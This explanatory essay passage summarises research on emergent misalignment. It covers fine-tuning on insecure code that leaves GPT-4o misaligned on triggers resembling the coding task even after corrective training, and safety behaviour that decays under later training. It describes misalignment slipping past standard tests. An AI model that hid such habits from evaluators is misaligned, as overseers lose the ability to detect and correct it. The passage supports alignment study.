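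The spread can also be benign. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning a model on a set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated ones. The alarming cases all began with bad examples, and careful training on honest physics examples might improve an AI's conduct elsewhere. But harmless training in one field can also weaken good behaviour that an AI learned earlier. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that a model's safety behaviour deteriorates when developers train it in safety first and in mathematics and coding later. The paper's method avoids this by training separate experts and merging them.

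A developer who noticed such a change could try to correct it with more examples of good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes trying this on GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding task, it still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. If a physics AI had picked up a bad habit from its physics training, a test made of everyday questions could likewise miss it, and the habit would be most likely to return when the AI worked on physics again.
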